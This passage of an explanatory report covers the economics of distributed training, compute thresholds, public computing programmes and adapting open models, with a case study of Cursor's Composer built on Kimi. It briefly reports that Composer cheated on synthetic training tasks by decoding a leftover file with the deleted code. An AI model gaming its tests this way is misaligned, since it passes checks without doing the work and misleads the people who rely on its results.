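Compressing the 145 gigabytes about 150-fold reduces them to one gigabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send. The sites send it only once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls more than 4,000-fold.

The price is wasted computation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates it by multiplying three factors:

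useful share of compute = interval factor × compression factor × divergence factor.

Waiting longer between exchanges wastes 2–10% of a run's compute, and compression wastes only about 1%. Divergence is the more serious problem, wasting 10–85%, because copies of the model that train apart learn different things, and averaging two good solutions can produce a poor one. This loss grows with more sites and smaller models. The three losses compound, so a run that loses 9%, 1% and 40% would get the benefit of 54% of its compute. In Rahman's simulations, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as in one cluster.

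Memory causes a further loss. If every site must hold the whole model, the smallest site limits the model's size, and the developer trains a small model on far more text than is worthwhile. Several sites can split one copy between them, but then they must exchange data at every step, and compressing that data does more damage.

Completed runs are still small. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used chips from 30 contributors on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. This took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest published run using these methods is Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could join. It took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the lower estimate for Kimi K3 and about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. It matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, after training on substantially less text.

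Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster, which suggests that distributed training has limited uses. Spreading a run across several sites increases the number of chips it needs. Universities that already own chips in different places might gain from pooling them, but a start-up that has to rent its chips will nearly always do better to rent them in one place.

### Spread-out training and compute thresholds

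The same methods worry people who want to enforce limits on training, because most enforcement proposals rely on large data centres being easy to find. Rahman concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold by spreading a forbidden training run over sites too small to require registration. Exceeding the strictest proposed treaty limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, would be cheap. Exceeding California's 10²⁶ would take billions of dollars of hardware, and Rahman accepts that nobody has a good economic reason to do it today.

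The upper end of this is uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to models up to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. Scattered training would also produce worse models than normal training with the same compute. By Rahman's central estimate, a scattered run that did the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained in the usual way with a fifth of that. The finding is awkward for Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours very strict limits on AI development and drafted the treaty proposal in question.

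His remedies are mostly old-fashioned. He recommends tracking chips from sale onwards, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting suspicious sites, and using financial investigation and ordinary intelligence work. He would also require registration of any cluster that exceeds both a memory threshold and a speed threshold, because a site with little memory can't hold a large model. Limiting internet speeds or watching network traffic would probably fail, since a determined developer could get around both.

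Registration would affect honest developers too. The treaty proposal would require registration of any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers. Many university laboratories own that much. An annual form would do them little harm, but regular inspections would be a burden, and a memory limit would cover still more laboratories.

### What public computing can provide

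Governments own machines large enough to train a model like Kimi K3. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. At 15–35% of peak speed, the whole machine could do between 2.8 and 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, at least three times the lower estimate for K3's pre-training. But JUPITER is meant to serve hundreds of projects, so no single project gets the whole machine for 90 days.

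By late 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres with support staff for AI projects. Start-ups and small companies can use them free for research and innovation. The simplest applications offer up to 5,000 or 50,000 GPU-hours, while larger requests go to expert review. On H100-class chips, 50,000 hours comes to at most 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but pre-training a model like Trinity Large would take at least 20 such awards.

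The EU has also planned up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and announced €20 billion towards them in February 2025. One of these, filled with B200s and working on a single model for 90 days, could do 2.6 to 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as training Grok 4 took. That would be a frontier run by 2025 standards, but an ordinary one well before the end of the decade if frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Private partners who help pay for the gigafactories will also want much of the computing time for themselves.

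The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), is more limited. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives American researchers, teachers and some small companies time on government supercomputers and donated cloud services. Hundreds of projects share it, so a typical award is suited to experiments. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years, less than half the $6.3 billion that Reflection's contract with SpaceXAI comes to over three and a half years.

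Ai2 got a better deal outside the pilot. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years to build open models for science. That is the largest sum of its kind in the United States, but it would cover only about one month of Reflection's rent.

Public programmes come closest to the frontier when they concentrate chips on one developer. India's government buys time on more than 38,000 chips and offers it to companies and researchers at a subsidised price, but in 2025 it set aside 4,096 H100s for six months for one start-up, Sarvam AI. At the usual efficiencies, that is 1.0 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pre-train K3 on the lower estimate. Switzerland did something similar for Apertus. Such concentration is politically hard because every large award disappoints many other applicants. To produce K3, Sarvam would also have needed Moonshot's staff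 and its years of experiments.

### Whether the distance stays fixed

A developer that is seven months behind today will fall further behind if its budget stays flat while the leaders' spending grows. Rahman's paper cites estimates that better methods make pre-training three times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these gains make a flat budget go about four times as far every year. The leaders get the same gains and also spend more. If their spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, they make twelve months of the developer's progress in a little over six, and the developer falls nearly six months further behind every year. If their spending only doubles each year, as the record runs since GPT-4 suggest, the developer falls about four months further behind every year.

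This simple model leaves out distillation and borrowed ideas, which help followers more than leaders. Those probably explain why Beam isn't already further behind. But followers already use both, so these methods can't keep shrinking the gap forever.

Developers that build on published weights avoid most of these costs. If the best open base model is three months behind the frontier and a small team needs three months to improve it, the team will be about six months behind, however much frontier training costs, as long as a developer with far more money keeps publishing its weights. Ai2, Arcee and the Swiss institutions can't avoid these costs if they do their own pre-training, so they would need budgets several times larger to keep up.

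Reflection's position is less secure than its valuation suggests, because its budget is flat at $150 million a month through 2029. The company reportedly plans a larger model for early 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a Reflection model a 5% chance of taking the lead among open-weight models. To improve those odds, Reflection will have to keep raising money or earn it from a model that anyone can host without paying the company.

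## What remains open to smaller and specialised models?

A small team can still build a very good model for one kind of work, often for a few thousand dollars of computing, by starting from weights that a richer developer has published. Such models match much larger ones on some tests of coding, mathematics and medicine. But they store fewer facts and make more mistakes on long tasks, and their developers depend on other companies to pre-train new base models.

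### How to adapt a published model

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter because the software stores several numbers for each weight during training. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 510 gigabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight H100 chips. A common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, usually less than 1% of the total. If the team also stores the original weights in four bits each, it can fine-tune the same model on one H100. Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, though not on very large ones.

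Distillation can work with very few examples. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 hard questions, collected step-by-step solutions from a Google model and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on them. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 8 of 30 problems to 17. The team later used solutions from DeepSeek's R1, an open model, instead and did at least as well.

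Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score attempts, not worked answers. In early 2025 a Berkeley team used this method to make DeepScaleR from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

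Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks a 32-billion-parameter model from 64 gigabytes at 16 bits to 16 gigabytes at four. GPTQ, a method from 2022, can compress a 175-billion-parameter model this way in about four hours on one chip. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues found that storing weights in four bits barely reduced reasoning models' accuracy, but that using fewer bits risked larger losses, especially on hard problems.

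The table gives rough costs, using the earlier assumptions about chip speed and a price of up to $3 an hour. DeepScaleR's cost is the team's own figure.

| Method | Example | Compute | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | One H100 for 2 to 4 hours | About $10 at most |
| Distillation | s1, 1,000 worked solutions | 4–9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | About $20 |
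| Reinforcement learning | DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | About 10²¹ FLOP | 3,800 hours on A100 chips | $4,500 |
| Compression | 175-billion-parameter model | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | One A100 for 4 hours | About $12 |

These costs cover only the successful runs. A project will also have failed runs, and the people who collect the examples and check the results will usually cost far more than the chips.

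### Where small and specialised models keep up

The next table compares some of these models with larger or more general ones. Most of the scores come from the developers themselves.

| Test | Smaller or specialised model | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | KAT-Coder-V2 | 79.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral Small 2, 24 billion parameters | 68.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
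| MedQA (medical exam questions) | MedGemma, 27 billion | 87.7% | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | About 90% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | gpt-oss-20b, 21 billion | 91.7% | gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion | 92.5% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | s1, 32 billion | 59.6% | OpenAI's o1-preview | 73.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | gpt-oss-20b, 21 billion | 6.7% | gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion | 16.8% |

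The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained separate experts in five areas, such as web development and command-line work, then distilled them into one model. Kuaishou offers KAT-Coder-V2 through its own platform. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes KAT-Dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the previous generation. Mistral AI's Devstral Small 2 is also open, and is small enough to run on a good desktop computer.

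SWE-bench Verified probably makes these coding models look closer to the frontier than they are. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks are public and often end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. The benchmark also does a poor job of distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although GPT-5 is much better on more varied work.

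The medical result is more impressive because it shows how much specialised training added. Google made MedGemma from its general model Gemma 3, which scored 74.9% on the same questions at the same size. Specialised training also raised the score of a version with 4 billion parameters, small enough to adapt for a phone, from 50.7% to 64.4%. But the exam questions supply all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so they don't test whether a model can work out what to ask, as a doctor must.

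Medical training doesn't reliably help either. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared other teams' medical models with the general models they were built from. The medical version was better in 12% of comparisons, about equal in 50% and worse in 38%. A hospital planning to fine-tune a model should therefore test the unmodified one first.

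Models for personal devices have improved quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a model running on one expensive gaming graphics card could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real delay could be longer, because small open models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Such a model is already good enough for someone who wants help with mathematics or short programs without sending private files to a company.

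### Where they fall short

Small models store fewer facts than large ones. On SimpleQA, which asks for facts such as dates and names, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of the questions correctly and 91.4% incorrectly, declining the rest. The larger gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly. The two are almost equal at competition mathematics, so a method of reasoning apparently fits into far fewer weights than a large store of facts. Connecting a small model to a search engine or a company's documents helps a good deal, provided the model looks things up when it needs to.

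Weakness on long tasks is harder to fix, because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested models on long tasks, giving them all the facts and the plan so that they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even when the small ones were perfect on a single step. Models also made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context.

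Specialised models also tend to do worse on problems unlike those in their training. Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor trained for its own programming tool, scores about the same as GPT-5.5 on Cursor's test of everyday programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which includes puzzles such as computing chess moves, it scored 69.3% to GPT-5.5's 82.7%, according to Cursor's *Composer*. But the general model Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.4%, so GPT-5.5 may be unusually strong at this kind of work.

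### How Cursor built Composer on Kimi

Cursor's Composer is the best-documented case of a company turning an open model into a leading commercial product. Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is the same size as K2, as the base after comparing models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing information, and how fast they would run.

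For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor first continued pre-training K2.5 on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a simulated Cursor editor, with the same tools customers use. Training rewarded working code and clear communication, and penalised wasted effort more heavily on easy tasks than on hard ones. Cursor used chips in three regions, and the computers that generated attempts did not need a direct connection to the ones that updated the weights. Each update changed the trillion-parameter model so little that the compressed difference was only a few gigabytes.

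Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for K2.5, 58.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for GPT-5.4. Cursor builds this test from its own engineers' work, which makes it realistic but favours a model trained in the same editor. The improvement over K2.5 was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's evaluation and 73.0% in Moonshot's report.

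Composer 2.5 followed in May with the same base and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains one way to make them. A model deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild the feature well enough to pass the original tests. Composer sometimes cheated, for example by decoding a leftover file that contained part of the deleted code. A small team that copies the method will need to watch for cheating, because a model that learns to cheat can score well in training but be useless to customers.

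Composer 2.5 costs $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixth of the launch price of Kimi K3. Customers can use it only through Cursor's products, so it is not an open model. Cursor left Kimi out of its announcement of Composer 2, and one of its founders later called this "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

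### How much of Composer is Cursor's own work

Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5. A split sometimes cited for that model, a quarter from Kimi and three-quarters from Cursor, is actually for Composer 2 and comes from Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president whom eWeek quoted. Cursor hasn't published the underlying FLOP counts, and it had an obvious reason to stress its own contribution after the criticism over Kimi.

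Both shares are far above the threshold at which European law treats someone who modifies a model as a provider. That threshold is added compute equal to a third of the original model's, which is a quarter of the new total. At 75%, Cursor added three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. At 85%, it added 5.7 times the original compute, or 17 times the threshold.

The absolute amounts are also large. Moonshot made K2.5, the base for Composer 2.5, by training K2 on roughly another 15 trillion tokens, which brought its pre-training to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, elie (2026) compared Cursor's budget to a pre-training run of 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On either figure, Composer 2.5 is above Europe's systemic-risk threshold, although K2.5 probably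 is not. The rules apply even though Cursor offers the model only inside its own products.

Cursor's share would have cost between $40 million and $185 million under the cost assumptions used earlier. Composer is therefore evidence of what a well-funded company can do without pre-training a model from scratch, but it provides very little evidence of what a small team can do.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold for becoming a provider. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning job in the table of costs would add less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Projects like the one at Thomson Reuters come closer to it. Three months of work on all its chips would be enough to cross the threshold if the company spent it on a single model the size of Kimi K2.

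### Narrow models outside the general-purpose rules

Some models are exempt from Europe's rules for general-purpose AI however much compute their training takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the usual cutoff. They include models that only forecast weather, simulate physical systems or play chess. They also include models that only transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or compose music, even though some of these produce words or pictures.

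A model that can competently do a wide range of tasks doesn't count as narrow, even if its developer sells it for one purpose. The Commission treats code as text, so a coding model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is initially treated as general-purpose. Composer can also write plans and answer questions, which would make it hard to present as narrow. A medical chatbot made from a general model probably keeps most of that model's general abilities, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't create provider duties.

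Small language models can also stay below the cutoff. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites a Commission example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $90,000 to $420,000. A university could train such a model from scratch and normally stay outside the rules.

Other rules still apply to the finished product. Software that helps diagnose patients may count as a medical device, and as a high-risk system under a different part of the AI Act, whatever the size of its model.

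### If new open base models stopped appearing

An existing model could stay useful for a fixed task for many years. Summarising support cases, as Airbnb does with Qwen, doesn't get harder when a better model comes out, and Airbnb can fine-tune its copy as its policies change.

A product that competes with the frontier has much less time. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, and Cursor was still getting near-frontier coding results from a model descended from it ten months later. In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, built on its year-old base model, and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then four months old. These cases suggest that a good base can support competitive products for about a year. After that, better post-training would probably stop making up for the older base, especially if closed developers keep improving as fast as they did in 2026.

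Old bases also become outdated because their training data contains nothing about recent events, medicines or programming tools. Search can supply some of this information, but more pre-training works better, and a group of companies could afford it. Training K2.5 on a trillion tokens of recent text would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $230,000 to $1.1 million. The compute used would be about a tenth of the one-third limit. This training would keep the model's knowledge current but wouldn't give it the design improvements of a new generation.

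Cursor decided to stop relying on Moonshot. With SpaceXAI, it is training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much compute as Composer 2.5 and a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s. By the estimates above, the training run will use at least 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the American state thresholds. Cursor may also drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Hardly any small teams could take the same route, because they would need a partner with a comparable data centre.

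The largest open models are becoming less useful to small teams. Adjusting all of K3's weights would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or more than 230 Nvidia B200 chips. Most small teams work with models of roughly 4 to 35 billion parameters, which come from a wider range of companies, including Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that already has a large model can make a small one fairly cheaply by distillation, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, and loses few customers by giving it away. The supply of small open models is therefore more secure than that of models like K3.
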